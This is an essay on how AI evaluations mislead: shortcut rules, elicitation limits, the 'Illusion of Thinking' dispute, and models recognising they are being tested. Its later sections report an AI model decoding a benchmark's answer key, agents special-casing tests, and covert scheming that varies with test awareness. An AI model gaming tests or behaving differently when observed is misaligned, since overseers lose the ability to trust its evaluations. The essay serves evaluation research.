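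To see whether this happens, they asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. But when a model had defined a concept correctly, it failed 40% of the tasks that asked it to produce an example and 40% of those that asked it to edit one. It also got about 27.5% of cases wrong when asked whether something was an example. (The study reports this figure as 0.55 because it doubles the error rate so that guessing scores 1.) GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then said that the word didn't rhyme.

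The study's comparison with people is weak. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think no one who understood the concept would make, but they didn't measure how often people who can define a concept fail the same tasks. Many people who can define a Shakespearean sonnet would struggle to write one. The models tested are also old, and current ones may do much better. The study does establish that some models could define a concept but failed to apply it, so a correct definition was poor evidence that they could apply it.

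As Mancoridis and colleagues note, a model's score can still predict how well it will answer further questions from the same source. Problems arise when someone uses the score to predict its performance on a different kind of task.

### Unintended rules in newer models

Researchers have since looked for unintended rules in models that reason at length before answering. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles about simple ideas such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The researchers also asked the models to state the rule.

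OpenAI's o3 model solved 75.6% of the puzzles when it received the grids as numbers and could run Python code, while people solved 73%. But about 27% of o3's correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or missed the intended idea, compared with about 7% of people's correct answers.

In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row, and each colour is coded as a number. The size of the numbers should not matter, but Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to find the values that occur least often, sort them, and return the second smallest. For the row 2, 5, 8, this rule gives the correct answer, 5. For the row 5, 2, 8, it still gives 5, although the correct answer is 2.

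The rule a model states may not be the one it used to find its answer. Beger and colleagues did check the stated rules against the grids that the models produced, and the two matched in more than 90% of the cases they examined. The comparison with people is less secure, because the people saw coloured pictures and might have used some of the same number tricks if they had seen digits instead. The researchers also couldn't classify about 19% of the rules that went with people's correct answers.

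In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles in the same style, each with ten test grids, instead of relying on models' self-reports. The best of the eight large reasoning models they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of the grids. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%.

If the model had either applied the right rule perfectly or found nothing useful on every puzzle, both of those last figures would be about 63%. The actual results suggest that it often found a rule that worked on only some grids. Careless slips could also explain part of the gap. A model that knew the right rule for every puzzle but slipped on one grid in 20 would solve all ten grids for only about 60% of puzzles (0.95¹⁰). Models do make such slips. When Beger and colleagues showed o3 the original puzzles as images, it stated the intended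 rule for 40.0% of them but produced the right grid for only 29.2%.

Mondorf and colleagues also trained a small network from scratch on the new puzzles. It solved all ten test grids in 2% of the puzzles when given three worked examples per puzzle, and in 58.3% when given 24. Many rules can fit three examples, and each further example can eliminate some of them, though the network also benefited from more practice. The study covered only models with published weights, so the strongest models of late 2026 may do considerably better on these puzzles.

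### How altered questions narrow the options

Testers who can't look inside a model can still learn a good deal by changing a question and seeing how the answer changes. Suppose a model correctly answers that a shop with 12 boxes of 8 pencils has 96 pencils. If a tester changes the numbers to 13 and 7, a model that has memorised the answer 96 will be wrong, while one that multiplies will give 91. The tester can also add that five of the boxes are blue. If the model subtracts five, it may be using every number it sees, whether or not it matters.

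A counterfactual version keeps the task but changes a background convention. In base nine, for example, each column carries at nine instead of ten, so 27 + 35 = 63. A model that answers 62 has done ordinary addition. Here the wrong answer is more informative than a plain fail, because it points to the rule that produced it. (The answer doesn't reveal the steps of the addition, which researchers can study only from inside the model.)

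Each change can cause errors that don't show a lack of understanding. New numbers may make the sum harder, and a sensible reader may assume that an added detail in an exam question is there for a reason. Base nine is unfamiliar, so a model could understand addition and still fail for lack of practice. It helps to check separately that the model can count in base nine, and to give people the same altered questions.

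Testers should also compare each model's answers to the original and altered versions of each problem, which D'Amour and colleagues call a contrastive evaluation. Suppose models E and F each solve 80 of 100 original problems and 80 of the 100 altered ones. E solves both versions of 80 problems, while F solves both versions of only 60 and just one version of the other 40. Their average scores are identical, but F's success depends much more on details that shouldn't matter.

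When testing agents, which act over many steps, testers can change the surroundings as well as the question. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, argue that this should become a standard part of evaluation. They say a score fails to identify a property if two agents have the same score but differ in that property. In one of their examples, one coding agent writes special code for the exact cases in the tests, while another repairs the underlying fault. Both pass, but a tester can often tell them apart by reading their edits or running the edited programs on new cases.

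Cherep and colleagues also describe an experiment in which software changed prices, ratings and small nudges on shopping websites, one factor at a time, while AI agents were using the sites. The agents reacted to all three far more strongly than people did. This shows which factors the agents' choices depended on, but not how the models used those factors to choose.

Errors can also help rule out explanations of how a model reaches its answers. In *TempoBench* (2025), models had to identify the causes of events in a sequence. Models without extended reasoning found about 94% of the true causes, but only about 48% of what they listed was correct. Models with extended reasoning found about 52% of the true causes, and about 65% of what they listed was correct. The first group listed too much, while the second missed nearly half of the causes. F1, the usual way to combine such figures, would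 obscure this difference by giving fairly similar scores of roughly 64% and 58%.

Shared errors are some evidence that a model works like a person, and more accuracy can make the resemblance weaker. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of models that interpret images, measures how often a model gives the typical human answer, right or wrong. Call this agreement B. Then

accuracy − B = (share of items where the model is right and people are wrong) − (share where the model makes the same mistake as people).

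Suppose people typically get 90 of 100 items right. A model that gets every item right matches people's answers on only 90% of them. A model that copies all ten human mistakes is 90% accurate but matches people's answers on every item. Perfect agreement would rule out any mechanism that makes different mistakes on those items, but it would not prove that the model works as people do.

### Does the mechanism matter if the answers are right?

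Someone who only wants working software may not care how a model produces it, just as people don't mind that a pocket calculator works in binary. A method that seems less intelligent can even be the better one. Cherep and colleagues mention a simple controller for walking robots that repeats a fixed rhythm and ignores the robot's sensors. It was competitive with more complex, learned controllers on the usual benchmarks, and it kept working when noisy sensors made the learned ones much worse. Beger and colleagues accept that reasoning unlike a human's may be welcome when the aim is to find new patterns in scientific data.

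Human reasoning is opaque too. We license surgeons without being able to read their brains, and their own explanations of what they do may be wrong. That is a fair objection to anyone who demands a full account of a model's mechanism before trusting it with anything. But we have long experience of people to help us interpret a surgeon's exam results. We have much less experience of AI models, and some of it goes out of date with each new model.

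So I think the reply succeeds where we have good evidence that the model behaves correctly across all the situations that matter. An average score is rarely enough. Suppose one request in 1,000 is a kind that a model's shortcut gets wrong. A random sample of 500 requests has a 61% chance of including none of these (0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61). If it includes one, the score falls by only 0.2 percentage points. A product that handles a million requests would receive about a thousand of them.

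Testers can write such items deliberately, as McCoy and colleagues did, but they first have to guess what the shortcut might be. The range of inputs can also change after the test, for example when a clinic buys a new retinal camera.

However many items a benchmark contains, most possible inputs remain untested, and people need a reason to expect the same behaviour on those. Knowing the mechanism can provide that reason, as it does for bridges and ordinary software. It can also show where to expect faults. In 1994, a mathematician found that Intel's Pentium processor got some divisions slightly wrong. Intel estimated that the fault affected about one random division in nine billion, so ordinary testing could easily miss it. The cause was a few missing entries in a table inside the chip. Once engineers knew that, they could work out which divisions were at risk, including ones nobody had tried.

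## Does a failed test show that the model lacks the ability?

Failures are hard to interpret when nobody understands how a model works. The model that solved 400 of 500 repair tasks may have been unable to do the other 100, or it may have needed more time, a better tool or a clearer request. The tests may also have been wrong, as they were for many SWE-bench tasks.

Testers call the effort to get a model's best performance elicitation. Let p(e) be the model's success rate on a task with one elicitation method e, meaning a particular combination of prompt, tools, budget and so on. If a model's ability is the best it can do with any method, then

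best p(e) among the methods tried ≤ best p(e) among all possible methods.

A test measures only how a model performs under the test's conditions. A genuine success gives a lower bound on ability, because it shows that the model can do at least this much under those conditions. A failure leaves the lower bound at zero, where it was before the test.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that tests can set lower bounds on what an AI system can do but not upper bounds. Testers have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out everything a model can do. More training, better software or a new way of interacting with the model could let it complete a task it used to fail. A model that has most of the skills a task needs might also learn the missing one from examples in its prompt.

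### From 5% to 100% with the same model

Their main example comes from 2024, when Meta released a benchmark that included tests of whether models could exploit one common class of software flaw. GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading model, scored 5%. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, put the same model in a different harness, and it scored 71% with one attempt and 100% with ten. (These are average scores that include partial credit, although Barnett and Thiergart describe them as shares of flaws exploited.) Meta's test had required an answer with no reasoning. The new harness let the model reason, use some tools, and try things and see what happened. It also checked the results automatically.

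More attempts alone would not have revealed this ability. Twenty attempts with the original prompt raised GPT-4 Turbo's score only to 20%. All the successes were partial, so Glazunov and Brand expected the score to level off at around 50%.

Small changes in wording can also affect scores. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 26% with 20 attempts in the new harness. Adding one sentence that stated the goal explicitly raised its score to as much as 72%.

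### How much a bigger budget helps

If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. Repeated attempts are useful only if a person or program can tell which one worked.

The best way to use a budget of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, depends on its size. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on 15 hard coding tasks with different token limits. With 1,000 tokens, the model solved 80% of the tasks by writing several separate answers and 58% by revising one answer in response to feedback. With 5,000 tokens, it solved 78% with separate answers and 93% with revision, so a tester who stopped at 1,000 tokens would have chosen the worse method for the larger budget.

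Scores on some benchmarks keep rising when models are given far more tokens than usual. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, mostly at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Raising the token budget for FrontierMath from 1 million to 10 million added 11.7 percentage points on average. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, raising it from 64,000 to 5 million added 11.9 points. The gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. On HealthBench, which tests medical conversations, a budget more than 600 times the usual one added only 0.3 points.

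A small gain doesn't always mean that a model has reached its limit. On TerminalBench, a set of tasks that models carry out by typing commands, going from 7.3 million to 10 million tokens added only 1.26 points. But this was also a small increase in budget. The gain works out at

1.26 / log₁₀(10/7.3) ≈ 9 points

for each tenfold increase, and all six models were still improving when they reached the limit.

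The scoring in this study was generous, since models could submit up to 999 answers per run and got credit if any of them was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the bigger budget added 15.5 points when the models were told whether each answer was correct, but 8.3 when they weren't. A programmer can often get such feedback by running the code, but someone who asks a model a medical question usually can't. These scores may therefore overstate how well the model would do for that person.

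A fixed token limit can also hide progress. One of AISI's tests is a simulated attack on a computer network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI reports that no model could complete it with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete, measured in human working time. With 2.5 million tokens, this length doubled every 67 to 91 days, but with 50 million it doubled every 40 to 50 days, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*.

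Further training is the hardest kind of elicitation to interpret, because it may create the ability it is supposed to reveal. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) describes image classifiers that relied on texture and so labelled a cat with an elephant's skin "elephant". After researchers retrained them on pictures in which texture gave no clue, they relied on shape. Firestone takes this to mean that they could have used shape all along, but the retraining may have taught them to. With language models, a few examples of the required answer format probably draw out an existing ability, while thousands of worked solutions may teach a new one.

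### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that the accuracy of reasoning models collapses once problems become complex enough. They tested the models on four puzzles that they made harder by adding pieces. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 31 for five disks and 255 for eight. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involve swapping coloured checkers and restacking blocks.

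The researchers gave models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 up to 64,000 tokens and collected 25 answers for each puzzle size. On every puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. Around that point the models also began to write less reasoning, even though they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi didn't help. The researchers suggested that current methods may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

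Lawsen (2025) attributed the failures to the test in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus. Each Tower of Hanoi move takes about 10 tokens to write, so a solution for 13 disks needs about 82,000 tokens, more than the models could produce. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, yet Apple had counted the models as failing these puzzles. Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. They nearly always wrote a correct one, though Lawsen ran too few trials for reliable statistics.

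The objection about length applies only to the largest puzzles. The 255 moves for eight disks take about 2,550 tokens, or 4% of the budget, and most models collapsed before nine disks. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that the models chose to stop early, since one had written that it would stop to avoid making its answer too long. But Apple's revised paper reports that the first wrong move with eight disks typically came at around move 40, and stopping early would not explain a wrong move. The revised paper drops Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, but keeps the claim of a collapse.

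In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They removed the problem of length in Tower of Hanoi by asking for only a few moves at a time, but the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. In River Crossing, it easily solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four people. It also had little trouble with three pairs and a boat for two, where the models Apple tested had mostly failed, so that failure reflected those particular models rather than a limit shared by all reasoning models.

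A steep fall in accuracy doesn't require reasoning to break down. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, it will complete 31 moves without a mistake 73% of the time (0.99³¹), but 255 moves only 8% of the time. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that this simple formula fits real results poorly, partly because a model's errors are related to one another. They propose that small errors build up inside the model until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong token. In one simple case of their formula,

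accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)),

where c is the length of the task and r is a noise rate. With r = 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at 100, 22% at 200 and 6% at 400. The noise rate is the same throughout, but a graph of the results would look like a collapse.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the full formula on eight kinds of task, including the Tower of Hanoi, with about 200,000 prompts. The formula fitted most of the results well but failed completely in one case. It could also explain why DeepSeek-R1's accuracy still collapsed when Apple removed the randomness from its choice of words, because the errors it describes arise before the model chooses a word. It doesn't explain why models wrote less reasoning on the hardest puzzles.

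Apple's study still shows that the 2025 models could not reliably write out a few hundred exact moves, even when they had room to do so. It is much weaker evidence of a fundamental limit on reasoning, because an accumulation of small errors could produce the same results. Lawsen's programs don't settle whether such a limit exists either, since the solution is in many textbooks and a model could have memorised it. Shojaee and colleagues defend their ban on such programs by comparing it to a mathematics exam that requires students to integrate by hand. The ban is reasonable for a test of careful step-by-step work, but it is a poor way to find out which problems a model can solve.

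### Competence and performance

Psychologists who study infants and animals face a similar problem, since their subjects can't explain why they failed. These psychologists distinguish competence, which is what a creature knows, from performance, which is what it does on a particular occasion. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they may just have poor control of their hands. When researchers showed babies objects resting on a surface and objects floating in mid-air, the babies looked longer at the floating ones. Firestone concludes that the babies had known about gravity all along.

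Firestone recommends the same care when comparing machines with people. Researchers can give the machine human limitations, give people the machine's limitations, or give each a version of the task that suits it. For example, some image classifiers, which must choose from a fixed list of labels, label a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle". When people also had to choose from such labels, they agreed with the classifier more often than chance.

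A fair human comparison for the Tower of Hanoi would require people to write out 255 moves as rows of numbers, with no disks in front of them, and a single illegal move would count as failure. Many people who understand the puzzle would fail. Buckner (2019), in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, calls the habit of judging other minds against an inflated idea of human competence "anthropofabulation".

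### When failure is good evidence

Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, but that might only be because they have the wrong vocal tract for speech. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, with people who taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. That failure is much better evidence than the failure to speak that chimpanzees can't learn a human language.

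A failed test is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability if models that have the ability would often fail too. Let h be the chance that a model with the ability would pass. If the model was equally likely to have or lack the ability before the test, and a model without it can't pass, then the probability that the model has the ability despite failing is (1 − h)/(2 − h). That is 41% if h is 30%, but only 5% if h is 95%. Repeating the same test adds less evidence than one might expect because every run shares the same weaknesses, as the 20 attempts with Meta's original prompt did. Failures with very different prompts and tools are stronger evidence, provided that the model is not deliberately underperforming.

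One way to estimate h is to try the test on a model known to have the ability, but a method that works for one model may not suit a weaker one. Project Zero's harness worked for GPT-4 Turbo, but the older GPT-3.5 Turbo scored only 21% in it with 20 attempts, hardly better than its 19% with the original prompt. Glazunov and Brand expected that the extra sentence that helped Gemini 1.5 Flash would have helped GPT-3.5 Turbo too, so the low score may not mean it lacked the ability.

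Testers can also check whether giving the model more resources still improves its results. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a much larger token budget barely improved one model's results on a set of hacking tasks, so the model probably didn't fail for lack of tokens. McFadyen and colleagues warn that a plateau like this may still come from the harness, for example if it handles long records of earlier work badly.

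Reading the records of failed runs can help to separate these explanations. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) gave AI agents 5 million tokens to build efficient solutions to large jobs. Some did much better when the researchers let them continue past the limit, but most still fell short. In 39 of the 60 original runs, the agent had stopped by itself and declared the job complete. One agent opened a file with a tool that showed only the first part and warned that it had done so. The agent ignored the warning, concluded that the file held 49 items when it held millions, and submitted 49 answers. A higher token limit would not have prevented that mistake, since the agent left almost all its tokens unused.

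Barnett and Thiergart allow one exception to their argument. To judge whether people could misuse a model, testers only need to know what an attacker could get it to do. If the testers are better at eliciting a model's abilities than any likely attacker, their failure is evidence that an attacker would fail too. Testers may have advantages such as a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, or the ability to train it further. They lose much of this lead if someone steals or publishes the weights. Barnett and Thiergart also doubt that current tests meet this standard.

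Failed tests can't prove a strict upper bound on a model's abilities, but they can be strong evidence that an ability is missing. Thousands of people have used GPT-3.5 Turbo in many different ways for years, and it would be very surprising if it could prove a famous open conjecture. A new model may be tested by only a few teams for a few weeks before its release, so its failures are weaker evidence.

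*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) recommends that testing continue after release, partly because users may discover new ways of prompting a model. Meta's low score for GPT-4 Turbo was out of date within months, although only the harness had changed.

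## What if a model behaves differently because it is being tested?

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. People test a model to learn how it will behave in ordinary use, so if it behaves differently when it recognises a test, the results can mislead even when the marking is perfect. A system doesn't need to be conscious to do this. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose engine software recognised the official emissions test and cut pollution only while the test lasted. The cars passed for years, until researchers measured the exhaust on the road. In a language model, training could produce a similar rule by accident, and nobody could find it by reading the weights.

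A model may detect a test without mentioning it, or mention it and still act as it otherwise would. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model for misalignment because the model so often mentioned being in a test. The evaluator had good reason to be cautious, but the mentions alone could not show that the model was acting differently because it was being tested.

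### How well can models spot a test?

In September 2026, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models the records of 413 tests and 333 real uses, such as chats and coding sessions that people had made public. After each record, the model answered up to five questions, for example whether the main purpose was to get a useful result or to measure the model's behaviour. With vₖ = 1 if answer k points to a test and 0 if it points to real use, the record's score is

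P(test) = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_K) / K.

The study measures each model's success by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each beat their company's older ones. Stronger models have come out since, and they may well do better.

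These figures are probably higher than the same models would reach unprompted, because the questions told them what to look for. The figures are also accurate only if the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked. The models relied partly on writing style. The identity of the model that wrote the replies explained about 11% of the variation in scores for real conversations, and every judge rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 the most realistic.

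Smaller models seem to rely heavily on how a question looks when judging whether it is a test. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (June 2026), Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues tested whether 37 models with published weights could tell test questions from real requests. Of these, 24 beat chance, and the best had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study. The best score fell to 0.622 on a set of 5,733 prompts in which some real requests looked like exam questions and some test questions looked like casual chat. Google's Gemma 2 9B dropped from 0.676 to 0.508, about chance, because it labelled nearly everything that looked like a benchmark question as a test. Format is a useful clue only as long as testers keep writing questions that look like exams.

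### Reading recognition from inside the model

If a model doesn't mention being tested, that is only weak evidence that it hasn't detected the test. Heidari and colleagues found an internal signal in each of six open models that separated test prompts from ordinary conversations. But at least 93.9% of each model's responses to a test of honesty gave no sign that the model had recognised it. The strength of the signal on a given prompt was also almost unrelated to whether the response mentioned a test, though with so few mentions, a strong correlation would have been hard to find anyway. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, likewise found that internal signals were generally stronger than what 11 models reported when asked.

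Anthropic has tried to put such signals into words. As a model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two further copies of the model to work as a pair. One copy receives an activation h and writes a short description of it. The other receives only the description and tries to rebuild the numbers, giving ĥ. Training rewards the pair for making the squared error

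‖h − ĥ‖²

as small as possible. A description that leaves out something important should lead to a poor reconstruction, so the first copy has to learn to put the content of the activation into words. After training, the pairs recovered 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations.

To look for evaluation awareness, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from each of Claude Opus 4.6's responses and generated a description for each token. A grading model checked whether each description referred to a test. The researchers counted a response as test-aware if at least one of its 50 descriptions did. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of the 186 descriptions they marked by hand.

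Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the descriptions pointed to evaluation awareness on 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems and in 16% of responses to a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding. The model never mentioned being tested in the destructive-coding test. The descriptions pointed to evaluation awareness in under 1% of real conversations that users had allowed Anthropic to train on.

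Nobody can directly observe whether the model has recognised a test, so the researchers checked whether the readings changed as expected. The readings rose when the researchers pushed the model's activations towards test recognition and fell when they pushed them away from it. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 benchmarks to look more like real requests, the readings fell or stayed the same.

But the descriptions often contain false details, such as quotations that appear nowhere in the text. The method also flagged two of 50 real coding sessions inside Anthropic, both about designing tests. On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the method detected awareness less often than the model openly stated it, apparently because a sample of 50 tokens can easily leave out the relevant passage in a long response. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the readings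 only for comparisons. The large difference between 26% and under 1% is good evidence that the model represents the two situations differently, but the true rate of recognition on SWE-bench Verified could be well above or below 26%.

Some of the descriptions named SWE-bench itself. Its problems have been public for years, so part of this recognition may be familiarity with the benchmark. Recognising the test is also less worrying on a coding benchmark than on a safety test, because a model has reason to fix the bug whether it thinks the task is a test or a real job.

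### The model that found the answer key

On some benchmarks, a model can score higher by recognising the test. BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts on the web, has 1,266 problems. On two of them, Claude Opus 4.6 inferred that it was being tested, identified the benchmark, and decoded a protected copy of the answers that it found online, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption*.

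This differs from ordinary contamination because the model found the answers during the test, so a search of its training data would not have revealed the problem. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model got around the test with the research skills the test was meant to measure.

The effect on the score was tiny. Anthropic improved its checks and flagged 11 problems that a team of Opus 4.6 agents had solved in unintended ways. When it blocked the leaks and reran those problems, the agents still solved eight, and their score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. For a single agent, Anthropic marked three more answers wrong without a rerun, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. Anthropic reported that a similar correction lowered the single-agent score of the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 74.72% to 74.01%. With 1,266 problems, the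 margin of error on the agent team's score is about 1.9 points, so nobody could have noticed the unintended solutions from the scores alone, and Anthropic had to check how the model reached its answers.

### Does recognition change what a model does?

To answer this question, researchers have to change only whether the model recognises the test. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, did this by editing models' written reasoning. They then counted covert actions, such as breaking a rule and hiding it. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that covert actions became more common when the researchers suppressed reasoning about being tested, and less common when they added it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) also cites this result, along with other experiments that found little effect.

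OpenAI and Apollo also trained models not to scheme. The training reduced covert actions but made the models more aware of their situation. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognizing tests better, in which case it would not fully carry over to ordinary use.

*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a similar experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic turned down internal features associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. This fits the idea that the model had behaved better because it recognised the tests. But a feature for suspicious content might also help the model notice harmful requests, so turning it down could cause misbehaviour directly.

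Other evidence doesn't fit the idea that models behave well only when they think they are being tested. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models 200 harmful requests and varied a sentence about the situation. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests, 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when told that the situation was real. If the models behaved well only when they expected to be graded, telling them that the situation was real should have raised compliance.

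Nayan and colleagues also compared six measures of evaluation awareness across the models. Of the 15 correlations between these measures, only one was significant, and it showed that models better at spotting tests were less swayed by how a harmful request was framed. A high detection score is therefore weak evidence that a model's safety results will change outside the test.

Recognising a test can also make a model either more or less likely to comply with a harmful request. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* notes that a model may comply more readily if the request seems to have no real consequences. The effect also depends on the kind of test the model takes the request for. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* studied the written reasoning of Qwen3-32B on a set of risky requests. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it took the request for a test of its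 ability to follow instructions than when it took it for a test of its limits.

The strongest evidence that recognition often changes nothing comes from Knecht and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalised evaluation awareness in language models has…*. They took eight open models and four benchmarks of 500 items each, on safety, alignment, moral dilemmas and political opinions. In some runs they inserted a sentence about being tested into the model's reasoning, and in others they cut such sentences and let the model continue without them. To allow for the disruption this causes, they also inserted unrelated sentences and made similar cuts that left the remarks about testing in place. They measured the change in the answers with Cohen's ω:

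ω = √(Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)² / qᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of answers of type i with the awareness and qᵢ the share without it. Inserting the sentence a third of the way through the reasoning gave an ω of at most 0.06 on any benchmark. That is about the size of a shift from 50–50 to 53–47. Removing the model's own remarks gave at most 0.12.

An inserted sentence had more effect at the very start of the reasoning, where it moved political answers 11.3 points towards "noncommittal". The researchers suggest that models settle on an answer early and mention the test afterwards, so later remarks have little influence. The averages also hide some large effects. The same kind of insertion moved one model, GPT-OSS-120b, 26.1 points towards left-leaning answers.

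This study covers only test awareness that the models stated in their reasoning. When mentions of the test were cut, the models often brought it up again, and it sometimes took up to 20 attempts to get reasoning without it. The models may therefore still have recognised the test when they didn't mention it. They also rarely misbehaved on the safety and alignment benchmarks. If a model misbehaves 2% of the time, recognising tests can't lower that rate by more than two percentage points.

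*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites similar evidence from a comparison of 25 models, in which compliance differed by more than 1% between the two conditions for only five. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which models control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning mentioned a possible test and 39% of the others. Recognizing a test may have made the model more careful, but an obviously dangerous task could also both look like a test and prompt more caution. In one episode, the model reasoned that refusing to pour a liquid might be the right answer, but decided that the test probably required pouring it, and did so.

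These results can all be right, since they come from different models and tasks. Recognising a test sometimes changes a model's behaviour a lot, but often hardly changes it at all. Testers can't tell how large the effect is just from knowing that a model noticed the test, so they have to measure the change in behaviour.

### The gap that an average can't show

Vishwarupe and colleagues call this difference the evaluation differential:

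ED = P_T − P_D.

P_T is how often the model shows some behaviour in settings that look like tests, and P_D is how often it does so on the same tasks in settings that look like ordinary use. P_T and P_D can differ for reasons other than the model recognising a test, such as the wording of the prompt. The UK's AI Security Institute found a 24-point gap on its scale for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, depending on whether the user asked a question or made a statement.

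An average score can't reveal the gap, because models with different gaps can have the same average. Suppose testers run half of their tasks in each kind of setting and report a single average. Model G misbehaves every time in the test-like settings and never in the others, while Model H misbehaves half the time in both. Both average 50%, but ED is 1 for G and 0 for H. More runs would make the average more precise without separating the two models. Most benchmarks provide even less information, because all of their tasks look like tests and P_D is never measured.

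The gap can turn a passing result into a failing one. In an example from Vishwarupe and colleagues, a model schemes in 5% of tests, and the developer claims that it will do so in at most 10% of real use. If the rate is 20 points higher in use, ED is −0.20, and

P_D = P_T − ED = 0.05 + 0.20 = 25%.

The 20-point gap is an assumption chosen to show the arithmetic. Whatever the actual gap, a success in a test still shows that the model can do the task.

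### Can testers make tests realistic enough?

A simple model shows what realism can achieve. Let t be the share of tests that the model takes for tests, and f the share of real tasks that it takes for tests. Let a be its rate of misbehaviour when it takes a task for a test, and b its rate when it doesn't. If nothing else differs between tests and real use,

ED = (t − f)(a − b).

The gap is zero if recognition doesn't affect behaviour (a = b) or if the model can't tell tests from real tasks (t = f).

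Test results can be useful even if the model recognises some of the tests. Suppose it fails to recognise half of them. It will behave as usual in that half, so if it misbehaves in 5% of all the tests, it misbehaves in at most 10% of those it doesn't recognise. That would be just enough to support the developer's claim. A model that usually misbehaves 25% of the time would have to recognise at least 80% of the tests to get a result of 5%. These figures assume that the model recognises tempting tests no more easily than dull ones, which is doubtful, because an improbable opportunity to commit blackmail tends to look staged.

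Anthropic rewrote benchmark questions to make them more realistic. One question from GPQA, a science benchmark, originally listed measurements of an unknown compound and four options. In the rewritten version, someone has just made the compound in the lab and wants help identifying it from four possibilities. Recognition of the test was no higher for any of the 11 rewritten benchmarks than for the original, though several of the decreases were small enough to be chance. Adding detail doesn't always solve the problem, however. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that recognition depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was.

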